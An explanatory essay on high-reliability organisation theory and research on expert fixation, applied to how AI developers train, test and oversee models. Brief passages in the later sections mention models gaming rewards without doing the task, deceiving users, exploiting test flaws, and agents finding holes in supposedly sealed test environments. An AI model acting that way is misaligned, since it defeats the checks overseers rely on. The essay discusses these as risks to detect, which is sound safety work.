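# High-reliability organisation practice in AI development: expertise, challenge and stopping work

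## What high-reliability organisations are and how the idea reached AI

A high-reliability organisation (HRO) is one that does hazardous, complex work over long periods with far fewer catastrophic failures than would be expected given how often they could happen. The standard examples are the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and some nuclear power plants. The term comes from a research project that Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Since 2018, some AI researchers have asked whether the companies that train the most capable AI models (AI developers) could learn to work the same way.

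Scholars of large technical systems had mostly concluded that an organisation running complex, dangerous technology under time pressure would sooner or later fail badly. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, the Berkeley researchers Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) accepted that experience seemed to support this view, but pointed to a small group of American organisations that did such work every day and appeared not to fail. The scholars' reasoning implied, for example, that an aircraft carrier would have regular disasters. A senior officer told the researchers to picture a carrier as San Francisco airport shrunk to a single short runway that rocks from side to side, with aircraft refuelling while their engines run, live bombs lying about, and a workforce of twenty-year-olds, half of whom have never been near an aeroplane.

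### Normal accidents and Three Mile Island

This reasoning came chiefly from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) partly in response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Perrow focused on two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or understand at the time. Tight coupling means that each step follows quickly on the last with no slack between them, so a fault spreads before anyone can work out what it is. Either property alone is manageable. A university has many unplanned interactions but usually has time to sort out the problems they cause, and engineers understand how the few parts of a tightly coupled dam affect one another. Perrow argued that a system with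 both properties will eventually have an accident that no single broken part explains. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent.

Both properties contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, which began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves in the backup lines closed, and a yellow maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown this. With too little water to remove the heat, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but then stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Cooling water was escaping, but the gauge they relied on suggested that the system held too much water,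 so they cut back the emergency supply.

The plant's complexity made it hard for the operators to put these ordinary failures together. The closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light belonged to separate systems, and each made the others harder to spot. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) notes another detail from Perrow's account: two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, so the extra instrument added to the confusion it should have reduced. Because of the coupling, the crew could not stop the plant and think. The reactor's automatic controls ended the chain reaction within seconds, but nuclear fuel goes on giving off heat afterwards. The backup lines stayed closed for about eight minutes. The relief valve leaked for more than two hours, and in that time the water fell below the top of the core and part of the core melted.

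Perrow thought that an organisation that is both complex and tightly coupled could not distribute authority in a way that suits both conditions. It needs to spread authority out so that people who face unexpected interactions are free to act on what they see, but tight coupling also requires it to concentrate authority so that responses are instant and uniform.

Perrow's claim was narrower than people often assume, though. For the 1999 edition he reviewed several later catastrophes, including the Bhopal chemical leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl explosion. He concluded that serious managerial failures had caused them and that the technology had not made them inevitable, as Andrew Critch and David Krueger point out in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long survey of research problems bearing on human survival. If bad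 management caused these disasters, better management might have prevented them, so it is worth knowing how to manage dangerous systems well.

### The Berkeley studies

Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that the group deliberately looked for organisations that had every opportunity to fail but had not, rather than starting from accidents. She lists the original sites as the Navy's Nimitz-class carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant (the 1987 article names the utility's grid management as the third). The project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organisations found that they faced much the same challenges. After that the researchers mostly watched. Questionnaires and formal interviews were of little use, because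 designing them requires knowing roughly what is going on, and there was no literature yet from which the researchers could learn this.

The carriers' reliability was at first harder to explain. People at the utility and in air traffic control attributed theirs to long training, careful selection and stable teams, but a carrier had little of that stability. Rochlin and colleagues found that half the officers left each year, nearly the whole crew turned over about every forty months, and the ship had to rebuild its way of working from scratch roughly every eighteen months. No one aboard knew every task involved in launching and landing aircraft safely, and the manuals covered only part of the process.

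Their explanation was that the ship worked as one enormous school. All but the most junior people aboard were teaching one job while learning another. Long-serving chief petty officers took their know-how from carrier to carrier. Newcomers asked why things were done a certain way, and someone had to have an answer. On this account, the turnover that ought to have been the Navy's great weakness also guarded against the complacency that can develop in a settled crew. The researchers were also surprised by how little the formal hierarchy governed flight operations. Although a carrier has a steep chain of command on paper, officers and crew planned the next day's flying through continuous argument and bargaining between units, much as colleagues of equal rank would.

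The nearest thing to a test of this in the article is a carrier whose preparation period the Navy shortened by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and the researchers judged that the risk to people and equipment was visibly higher. This was only one ship, and they relied on their impressions and did not count accidents. They were also writing for the Navy, which had hosted them, and they said they had seen only a few aspects of the work. Still, the episode fits their account better than it fits the idea that carriers are safe because of good equipment or strict rules, since neither changed in those two weeks.

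Rochlin later proposed six criteria for identifying an HRO, which Roberts reproduces. An HRO must operate safely to stay in operation, and it must also deliver its full service. It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little capacity. It is reluctant to learn its main task by trial and error, because the first error might be disastrous. Its people must manage the technology in real time, and outsiders notice and criticise any lapse almost immediately. The full-service criterion excludes, for example, a reactor that is safe only because it never runs. Roberts concedes that researchers have never settled on a definition and that most studies begin by choosing organisations already thought to be reliable, which is one reason critics dispute whether the HRO literature is sound.

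The Berkeley findings offer an answer to Perrow's dilemma. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, HROs decentralise decisions while centralising goals and culture. A sailor on deck can act alone because years of common training have given him and the captain the same idea of what must never happen. Williams and Yampolskiy also adopt a proposal by Shrivastava and colleagues that the two theories describe different periods in an organisation's life. HRO research applies while daily practice still matches the procedures, or nearly so. Perrow's theory applies later, when people have drifted away from the procedures and an emergency suddenly requires them to coordinate closely again. If that is right, high reliability is something people have to keep renewing. This would also explain why Karl Weick, the organisational theorist who joined the Berkeley group early on, disliked seeing "HRO" treated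 as a status that an organisation could earn and then stop thinking about.

### The five principles

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the research into five principles. Most writers on AI have these principles in mind when they mention HROs. Dietterich (2018) briefly summarises them in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, and the carrier studies provide examples.

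The first is preoccupation with failure. People in an HRO assume the system can fail in ways they have not yet met. They study known failures and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), and when nothing has gone wrong for a while, they suspect they have stopped looking hard enough. Naval aviators follow standard procedures called NATOPS, which Rochlin and colleagues call a "book of historical errors". NATOPS rules out actions that have ended badly and offers little guidance on how to do the job well.

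Reluctance to simplify means considering more than one explanation of an event. HROs encourage this by mixing backgrounds, rotating people through jobs and holding adversarial reviews. On an aircraft carrier, young officers bring ideas from elsewhere, and old chiefs defend the way the ship has always done things. Their arguments can be confusing, but they keep somebody always re-examining the details, including those of standard procedures.

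An organisation shows sensitivity to operations when some of its people always have an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing and keep asking whether anything other than the known inputs could be causing that behaviour. This takes a lot of talking and watching. Roberts reports that the carriers used twenty different communication devices, from radios to sound-powered phones, and a buddy system in which a second crew member observed the first.

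Commitment to resilience starts with accepting that some surprises will get past precautions. Teams practise improvising by recombining familiar procedures and forming temporary groups to deal with problems nobody has planned for. Carrier crews prepare by handling individual aircraft on the deck for weeks, then gradually adding traffic until they can coordinate launches and recoveries that leave little room for error.

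Under the fifth principle, deference to expertise, whoever knows most about a problem should make the decision, whatever their rank. Roberts says that decisions follow the hierarchy in routine operations but pass to the people with the relevant knowledge in emergencies and when the tempo is high. In the best-known example, from the flight deck, even a sailor of the lowest rank who sees a danger has a duty to suspend flight operations without asking anyone first. Superiors may review the decision afterwards, but they do not punish the sailor for being wrong.

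Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld originally called this fifth principle "under-specification of structures". They meant leaving the lines of reporting partly open, so that news of an anomaly travels throughout the organisation and might reach someone who recognises it. Weick and Sutcliffe's later book *Managing the Unexpected* calls the principle "deference to expertise". The original name is clumsier but in one respect more informative, because the later one implies that people can tell who the expert is, and they often cannot when they face a new kind of hazard.

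### What AI developers do

An AI developer's product is a model, a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A training run is the long computation that produces or improves a model. In the first stage, pre-training, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting text and other data. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, software sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts the numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers don't write the resulting abilities in by hand, so people discover what a model can do mainly by trying it.

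An evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as finding a security flaw in a piece of software. Others look for what it tends to do, such as cheating when a task proves hard. Evaluators increasingly test agents, which are models connected to tools like a command line or a web browser. The model issues a command, the surrounding software returns the result, and this cycle can repeat for hours without a person approving each step. Because agents take actions as well as answer questions, evaluators often run them in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet.

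Arrangements differ between companies, but the decisions are divided roughly as follows. Research leads propose a training run and managers allot the computing power. Engineers monitor the run and can halt or restart it. Evaluation and safety teams test the model as it develops, sometimes with outside testers, and report what they find. Senior executives then decide whether to release it, to whom and with what safeguards, often using thresholds in the company's own published safety policy. Employees may have been using the model internally for some time by then, so something can go wrong before the release decision. Rochlin's criterion that an HRO avoids learning its main task by trial and error fits this work badly, because trial and error is how AI developers learn most of what they know about a new model.

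### How the idea reached AI

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, came to HROs through Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None* (2018). In *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), a later version of his argument, he credits the book and its account of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with an automated defence system called Aegis. In 1988 the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. The Navy then overhauled the training of Aegis crews and adopted many HRO practices. Scharre suggested that only an HRO could safely deploy an autonomous weapon, and Dietterich applied the same idea to every high-risk use of AI.

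The first of Dietterich's three lessons was that people should treat the humans and the AI system as one team and design that team to meet the HRO standard. He wanted the software to monitor its own behaviour, the people working with it and the surroundings for anomalies and near misses, and to model its own expertise and theirs so that it could route each problem to the right person. His second lesson was that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it has no chance of being reliable. Police in South Wales had used face recognition at fifteen public events. It identified 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Police could perhaps tolerate that error rate when they have time to check each alarm, but not when an officer with a body camera is facing someone who may be armed.

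In his last and boldest lesson, Dietterich proposed that an AI system should watch the human team for overconfidence, complacency and similar faults, and should have the power to halt operations when it detects them, just as any human member of an HRO may. He asked that people be able to understand the system and predict its behaviour, but he named no test that it should pass before receiving that power. The note's examples also reflect its date, 2018. They are police forces, drivers and surgeons who use AI, and Dietterich hardly mentions the organisations that build it.

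In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, published in 2020, Critch and Krueger treated HROs as success stories to set beside the failures Perrow studied. They hoped that someone might one day turn the HRO researchers' recommendations into quantitative principles for groups of people who delegate work to powerful AI systems, but they left this to future research. A year later, Williams and Yampolskiy drew on both Perrow and the HRO researchers for a framework meant to help people judge how accident-prone an AI application is before it fails.

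Conversations with Critch also led Raemon, a writer on LessWrong, an internet forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place, to consider how HRO practice might apply to companies building AI. Raemon wrote *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022) after about ten hours' reading, and expected that companies would "someday" work on models that were dangerous to run. Raemon thought that tracking failures and auditing current practice would carry over to such companies. Deference to expertise seemed harder to apply, since the person who knows most about designing an AI system may have no particular sense of how it could go wrong. Raemon also suspected that people had been studying the wrong part of aviation, because the HRO studies covered flying existing aircraft, while developing a new model is more like designing a new aircraft.

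By March 2023 Raemon's tone had changed. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023) examines a plan, then popular at AI companies, to use weaker AI systems to help make stronger ones safe. The plan assumes that a company would stop if its next system looked too dangerous, and Raemon doubted that companies had prepared for this. People who build things for a living dislike going slowly, and those who disagree with a decision to stop can leave for a competitor. One group of hospitals reported that becoming highly reliable had taken about eight years, and some people in AI expected human-level AI sooner than that. Raemon concluded that large AI companies should begin at once and make the effort one of their top three priorities. The staff Raemon had spoken to seemed to place it in their top seven. Both rankings were Raemon's personal judgement, based on a decade of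 trying to change how groups behave.

In the same year, safety researchers included HRO practice in a broader argument about catastrophic AI risk. They treated accidents inside AI companies as a separate danger from misuse and races between rivals, and recommended HRO habits such as studying near misses. They added that these habits would not be enough, because AI developers understand their technology far less well than engineers understand nuclear reactors.

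Academic papers were still taking up the idea in July 2026. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites Roberts for the claim that an organisation can sometimes achieve strong safety with unreliable components if people actively manage the components' limits. This would appeal to anyone working with AI models, which are unreliable components. The paper also credits HROs with valuing maintenance, while other organisations mostly reward novelty. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies preoccupation with failure to safety researchers themselves, and proposes opening their safety claims to public audits and to critics outside the field.

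Comparisons with safer industries had meanwhile reached general readers. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins told the AI industry to learn from the airlines, whose own lessons came from civil aviation accidents that have killed about 185,000 people since powered flight began. In autumn 2026 the argument for learning from HROs also became public, through contributions that included an essay by David Robinson. By then the argument was about what existing companies ought to do.

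## Why skill can mislead in unfamiliar work

Deferring to expertise works only if the expert's skill fits the problem. On an aircraft carrier it usually does, because landing a jet tonight is much like landing one last night. Someone with just as much experience of AI models can still face a model that behaves unlike any earlier one. Psychologists have studied similar situations since the 1940s and have shown that skill can make people slower to see that a problem has changed, though the very best experts seem to be affected least.

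### How practice makes work automatic

In 1983, Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer interested in how people run automated plants, divided human performance into three levels. At the skill level, a person forms an intention and carries it out smoothly without conscious control, as in riding a bicycle. At the rule level, the person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure, which may come from experience, a colleague or a manual. At the knowledge level, no procedure fits, so the person has to spell out the goal, use their understanding of the system to predict what different plans would do, and pick one.

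Practice moves work down these levels. An engineer starting her first training run looks up every setting. After fifty runs, she types the launch command while talking to someone and recognises a common error message before she has read it. This frees her attention for other things. However, Rasmussen observed that people can usually report the rules they follow but cannot describe how they control skill-level performance or what information they rely on. If her skill depends on a feature of the old system, she may not know it, and so may not notice when that feature disappears.

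Psychologists disagree about how practice changes the way people solve problems. *Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, reviews several theories. In some, people learn to combine many small steps into one. In another, they remember the answer instead of working it out, because the stored solution comes to mind before slower reasoning can finish. Either way, a problem that looks familiar can prompt an answer before the person has thought about it.

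The British psychologist James Reason used Rasmussen's levels to sort errors. At the skill level, people make slips and lapses, in which the plan is right but the execution goes wrong, as when an engineer means to delete a test folder but types the name of the real one. At the rule level, they make mistakes by applying a rule that does not fit the situation, though it is often a good rule in other cases. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a teaching resource, lists the strength of a rule and the first exception to it among the causes of these mistakes. For example, always restarting a crashed run from the last saved copy will fail the first time corrupted data has already damaged that copy. Knowledge-level mistakes come from reasoning with a wrong or incomplete picture of the system, as when a team decides that a model cannot do a task without realising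 that the test software was cutting its answers short.

Slips are usually easier to catch than bad plans, because the action differs from what the person intended. Someone who carries out a bad plan perfectly gets no such warning. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, adds that even after people detect the problem, they may still argue about whether the plan was mistaken.

Rasmussen used testimony from the operators at Three Mile Island to illustrate how hard it is to stop treating a reading as a cue for a procedure and start treating it as evidence to reason from. One operator, Frederick, told Congress that he had interpreted the misleading water gauge through the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents its designers had anticipated. His colleague Faust said that "we were still trying to determine which procedure to go by", but nobody had written a procedure for what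 was happening.

### The four stages of competence

Corporate trainers often describe learning as four stages. In the first, unconscious incompetence, a person cannot do the task and does not know what they are missing. In the second, conscious incompetence, they have found out what they are missing. In the third, conscious competence, they can do the task if they attend to each step, and can explain why each step is there. In the fourth, unconscious competence, they do it without thinking.

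The model came from training manuals rather than laboratory research. Martin Broadwell, an American management trainer, described a version of it in 1969, and Noel Burch used it in courses at Gordon Training International in the 1970s. It does not appear in the major works of the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who is often credited with it. There is little evidence that people move through the four stages in order. The last two stages have better support because they resemble the phases of skill learning that the psychologist Paul Fitts described in the 1960s, in which performance starts out effortful and becomes almost automatic. Rasmussen matched his own levels to those phases.

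Trainers usually treat unconscious competence as the goal, but a skilled person in unfamiliar conditions should return for a while to the stage before it, conscious competence. Automatic performance responds to cues that used to go with the right action. In unfamiliar work, the same cues may call for a different action, and the performance will feel just as smooth. For example, a British driver leaving a French ferry port says "keep right" aloud at every junction. Most of her skill still applies, but she no longer trusts the habits she formed by driving on the left.

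This can be called deliberate expertise, which means using a skill while explicitly checking whether the present case resembles the ones on which the person learned it. It differs from deliberate practice, which is a way of training. The driver knows she is in France, but many experts do not realise that their work has become unfamiliar, so they have no reason to slow down.

### Experiments on fixation

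In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins showed that a little experience is enough to produce this blindness. He asked volunteers to measure out amounts of water with three imaginary jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) reproduces one of the problems, in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 100 units.

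Luchins gave people five problems that could all be solved with this routine, then two that also had a shorter solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, for example, the routine works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is simpler to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. More than 80% of the volunteers missed the shorter method. He then set a problem that only the shorter method could solve, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of people who had not done the five practice problems.

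Solving five puzzles doesn't make someone an expert, so Bilalić and colleagues tested the same idea with strong chess players. They set up a position that White could win in two ways. One was smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence taught to young players. The other was less familiar and took three moves. The researchers gave the players unlimited time and told them to find the shortest win.

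All the grandmasters found it. The players just below them often did not, and 12 other experts who saw both solutions badly overestimated how many would:

| Rank | Predicted to find the shorter win | Found it |
|---|---|---|
| International Master | 86% | 50% |
| Master | 74% | 18% |
| Candidate Master | 59% | 0% |

One of the 12 told the researchers, "You'll have to find a harder problem than this." The groups were small (the Masters' 18% was two people), but the next step strongly supports the result. When the researchers moved one piece so that smothered mate no longer worked, everyone who had missed the three-move win found it, so lack of skill had not been the problem. Bilalić and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by giving the altered position to weaker players. When the familiar solution was available, the experts performed about as well as players three standard deviations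 weaker did when it wasn't. In chess that is the gap between a Candidate Master and an average rated player.

A second experiment used positions more like those in ordinary games and asked only for the best move. The effect of rank was smaller there but in the same direction.

After spotting smothered mate, every one of these players went on looking for a shorter solution. Those who failed to find it searched for about as long as those who succeeded, typically between seven and ten seconds. In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) later tracked the eyes of expert players and found that they kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered to their first idea, even while they believed they were searching for alternatives. Telling experts to double-check may therefore not be enough, because the players who missed the shorter solution had already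 double-checked.

The familiar solution did win the game, and Luchins's volunteers did get their 20 units of water. Similarly, an AI engineer who blames a strange test result on a formatting bug, fixes the bug and sees the score improve has little reason to keep looking, even though there may have been a second cause.

Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the task itself by having bridge players compete against a computer under altered rules. The experts still played better than the novices, but deep changes to the structure of the game disrupted them more than the novices. Bilalić and colleagues object that altered bridge is a new game, at which nobody is an expert, so the result does not show that experts are inflexible at what they do. That objection is fair for chess and bridge, but it is less reassuring for AI developers, because a new model can look identical to its predecessor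 on the screen while following different rules, without anyone announcing which ones have changed.

### Routine and adaptive expertise

The grandmasters' success suggests that some kinds of expertise transfer better to unfamiliar problems than others. The Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki proposed in 1986 that there are two types of expert. Routine experts are fast and accurate at a fixed kind of problem. An abacus master, for example, can calculate very quickly without needing to know why the bead movements give the right answer. Adaptive experts understand why their procedures work, so they can change them or invent new ones when conditions change.

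Hatano and Inagaki thought that circumstances strongly influenced which type a person became. People learn to adapt when the task varies, when experimenting carries little risk, and when those around them value understanding over quick results. AI developers' work varies a lot, but a team with a release date next week has a strong reason to reuse whatever fixed the last problem and less reason to find out why it worked.

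Bilalić and colleagues attribute the chess grandmasters' flexibility to their larger and better organised store of chess patterns, which let the second solution come to mind within a few seconds. On that account, flexibility comes mostly from more expertise of the same kind. If so, an AI company could reduce fixation by hiring and keeping extremely experienced people, but only for work that has existed long enough for anyone to become that experienced.

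### When intuition deserves trust

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published a joint article on when experts should rely on their intuition. Kahneman had spent his career showing that confident judgements are often wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters, nurses and others whose quick judgements are often right. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, so they subtitled the article "A Failure to Disagree".

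Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory. Intuition is reliable only when the environment is regular enough for cues to go with particular outcomes, and when the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Firefighters and nurses have both. A burning building gives signs before it collapses, and a commander soon learns whether he read them correctly. People who forecast political events decades ahead lack that regularity, and Philip Tetlock's long study found that highly educated experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

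People can learn from an environment that is regular but uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the odds stay stable long enough to learn. Some environments are worse than irregular because their feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on a ward would soon develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

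Expertise can also be uneven within a single field. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain well but hail less well. Auditors may be good at checking the money a firm is owed but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. It breeds overconfidence because people carry the confidence they earned on one task over to the next. Feeling sure is little help in finding the limits of one's skill, because skilled and unskilled intuitions feel much alike. Deliberate expertise therefore requires people to check their experience rather than their confidence, by asking how many similar cases they have seen and how they found out whether they were right.

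### Four tasks in AI development

Applying Kahneman and Klein's conditions to AI development is an inference, because they were not writing about AI developers. Whether a developer's work meets those conditions varies a good deal from task to task, even for the same person on the same day.

Debugging a training run comes closest to firefighting. Engineers watch a curve that shows how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. When the curve jumps, common causes include a faulty chip, a bad batch of data and a setting that makes the adjustments to the model too large. Engineers can often see within hours whether a fix has worked. Both conditions therefore hold reasonably well, although few people have had much practice with the very largest runs. But they hold only for keeping the run stable. In reinforcement learning, the score can rise because the model has found a way to get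 points without doing the task, and the curve then looks best when something has gone wrong. In that case, an engineer's learned habit of relaxing when the curve is smooth is misleading.

Evaluators also read transcripts, the records of what an agent did during a test, often with the reasoning it wrote along the way. Some cues are reliable. If an agent reports that its program passed a check, for example, a reader can run the check. Readers get plenty of practice but incomplete feedback. When a reader flags something suspicious, colleagues investigate and she learns whether she was right. But if she wrongly passes a transcript as harmless, usually nothing happens, so she could read thousands without discovering what she misses. This problem would get worse if the company trained the next model to produce transcripts that readers approve of. Readers' judgements would then influence the transcripts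 they inspect, which could look better whether or not the model's behaviour had improved.

Predicting what a new model will do mostly fails both conditions. Researchers can forecast fairly well how average prediction error will fall as they add computing power, but this does little to help them predict whether a model will deceive a user or exploit a flaw in a test. A researcher sees only a modest number of new models in a career, each differs from the last in several ways at once, and it may take months of use to show whether a prediction was right. Expertise is therefore likely to be fractionated here. Someone who has correctly forecast the error curve several times has good reason to trust their forecast of the next one, but very little reason to trust their predictions about behaviour.

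Security engineers also get poor feedback when they judge whether a test environment is sealed, even though computer networks follow fixed rules and every permitted connection can be traced. An environment with an undiscovered hole looks exactly like a sealed one until something gets out, so a series of tests without an escape may mean that the sealing is good or only that no agent tried the right connection. Past tests also involved weaker agents. A configuration that held fifty of them has not been tested against one that is better at finding flaws than the engineer who built it. She may have excellent intuition about which connections her colleagues tend to leave open by accident, but no experience of an agent that searches for openings.

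### Estimated and measured speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually direct test of how well skilled people judge their own work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on the large software projects in the study for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmers could use AI.

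Before the study, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts had also predicted time savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They had years of feedback on that, but almost none on how AI affected their speed, because they did each task only once, with AI or without it, and nobody saw how long the other way would have taken. This looks like fractionated expertise within a single job. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed, although Becker and colleagues found the evidence on this unclear.

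The trial was small, with a plausible range for the slowdown of 2% to 39%, and it tested the tools of early 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI and the newcomers 4% less, but the plausible range for each estimate included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI for half their tasks, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them by hand. The experiment therefore lost the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the true gain was likely larger. The original trial is poor evidence of how much AI tools help programmers now, but its finding that people misjudged their own speed does not depend on whether the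 tools have since improved.

METR's May survey (2026) suggests that the misjudgement may persist in some form. The 349 technical workers surveyed reported a median threefold gain in speed, and a median gain of between 1.4 and 2 times in the value of their work. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may do different work, or have overreacted to the earlier trial, but METR leans slightly towards thinking that knowing about the trial had made them more accurate. If so, experts can learn to correct a misjudgement once someone has measured it.

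### The case for leaving experts alone

Paying attention to a practised skill can also make performance worse. In experiments published in 2002, Sian Beilock and colleagues asked experienced golfers to attend to their swing while putting, and experienced footballers to attend to their feet while dribbling. Both groups did worse than when an unrelated task distracted them, while beginners at football did better when they concentrated on their feet. The University of New Mexico's summary of Reason's scheme lists "overattention" beside inattention at the skill level. A person who stops to check a routine halfway through may lose their place, then skip a step or repeat one.

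These findings apply most clearly to fast physical skills. An engineer deciding whether to trust a test result has time to think. Even so, a company that asked its staff to justify every keystroke would slow them down and probably cause some errors. The case for conscious competence is much stronger when someone is choosing a plan or accepting an explanation than when they are typing.

A larger objection, from Klein's field research, is that real experts often cope well with surprises. Fire commanders usually thought of only one option, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem, although Klein and his colleagues had expected them to choose between two. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot dangerous infections before blood tests detected them. At first the nurses could not explain how, but careful interviews identified the cues they used, some of which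 had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few cues were the opposite of the signs in adults, so a nurse who deliberately reasoned from the adult textbook would have done worse than one who trusted her intuition.

Klein also considers it part of expertise to notice when a case is abnormal. A good physician senses that a set of symptoms fits no familiar disease and starts a deliberate search. If experts generally do this, they will slow down when they need to without being told.

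The chess players did not, but they faced a position in which nothing looked abnormal. This difference may be the best way to reconcile the two bodies of work. Experts are good at noticing when familiar things are missing or out of place, but much worse at noticing something better, or something dangerous, when everything familiar is also there. Klein's examples also come from fields that meet the conditions he and Kahneman set out. Researchers in his tradition usually identify experts by asking their peers, who judge by a history of success, and peers in a new field have less history to go on. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who had long experience of fires but no chance to learn about the one they faced, in a skyscraper whose structural supports had lost their heat shielding.

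### Louis Slotin and the screwdriver

Louis Slotin's death, often told as a story about an overconfident expert, fits the argument for conscious competence less neatly than it first appears to. On 21 May 1946 Slotin, a Canadian physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, was showing colleagues how to bring a plutonium core to the edge of a self-sustaining chain reaction. He lowered a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over the core to reflect escaping neutrons back into it, and used the blade of a screwdriver to keep the half-sphere from closing completely. The screwdriver slipped, the half-sphere dropped, and a burst of radiation filled the room before Slotin knocked the half-sphere away. He died nine days later. The seven others present survived the exposure.

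The work was familiar to Slotin, who had done the demonstration many times and knew the physics thoroughly. He also knew the danger, because the same core had killed his colleague Harry Daghlian the year before, after Daghlian dropped a brick of reflecting material onto it. If Slotin had asked himself whether this case resembled the ones he had learned on, he would have been right to say yes.

In Reason's terms, Slotin's fatal error was a slip. Attentive people make slips too, so watching his hand more closely might not have saved him. His worse error came earlier, when he chose a method that left no room for a slip. He did without the spacers that the usual procedure called for, which would have stopped the half-sphere from closing. His work met Kahneman and Klein's conditions for the physics, because his instruments gave him immediate and accurate feedback on how close the core was to a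 runaway reaction. It did not meet them for the risk, because he had no feedback on how close the screwdriver was to slipping, and each successful demonstration made the method look safer than it was.

An AI team that has run many tests without incident can be in the same position, skilled at running them but unable to learn from the uneventful ones how narrow the safety margin was. To find out, someone would have to ask, while everything is going well, what would happen if a person made an ordinary slip. After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped doing these experiments by hand and switched to machines that staff operated by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away.

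## Practices that keep skilled work deliberate

Remote control protected the physicists at Los Alamos from their own slips, but most hazardous work still needs skilled people close to it. Surgeons, pilots and reactor crews use routines that make them stop and think at set moments, even when no one feels unsure. Researchers have tested some of these routines in large trials and others hardly at all. Any of them can do little good if people learn to go through it without thinking.

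### Before the job: briefing, pre-mortem and rehearsal

A briefing is a short meeting before a job in which team members go over the plan, their roles and anything unusual. In an operating theatre it may take three minutes. If the surgeon mentions that an earlier operation left scar tissue around an artery, the anaesthetist can have extra blood ready. Without the briefing, they might not discover that they had different expectations of the operation until the patient bled.

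Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied a training programme built around briefings and debriefings in American veterans' hospitals. Surgical deaths fell by 18% in a year at the 74 hospitals that had taken part, compared with 7% at 34 still waiting for the training. The study was not randomised, and the programme also included checklists and coaching, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the briefings.

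Briefings become less effective when the leader says the same thing every morning and people stop listening. A leader can counter this by always explaining how today's job differs from the last one, which is also the check that deliberate expertise depends on.

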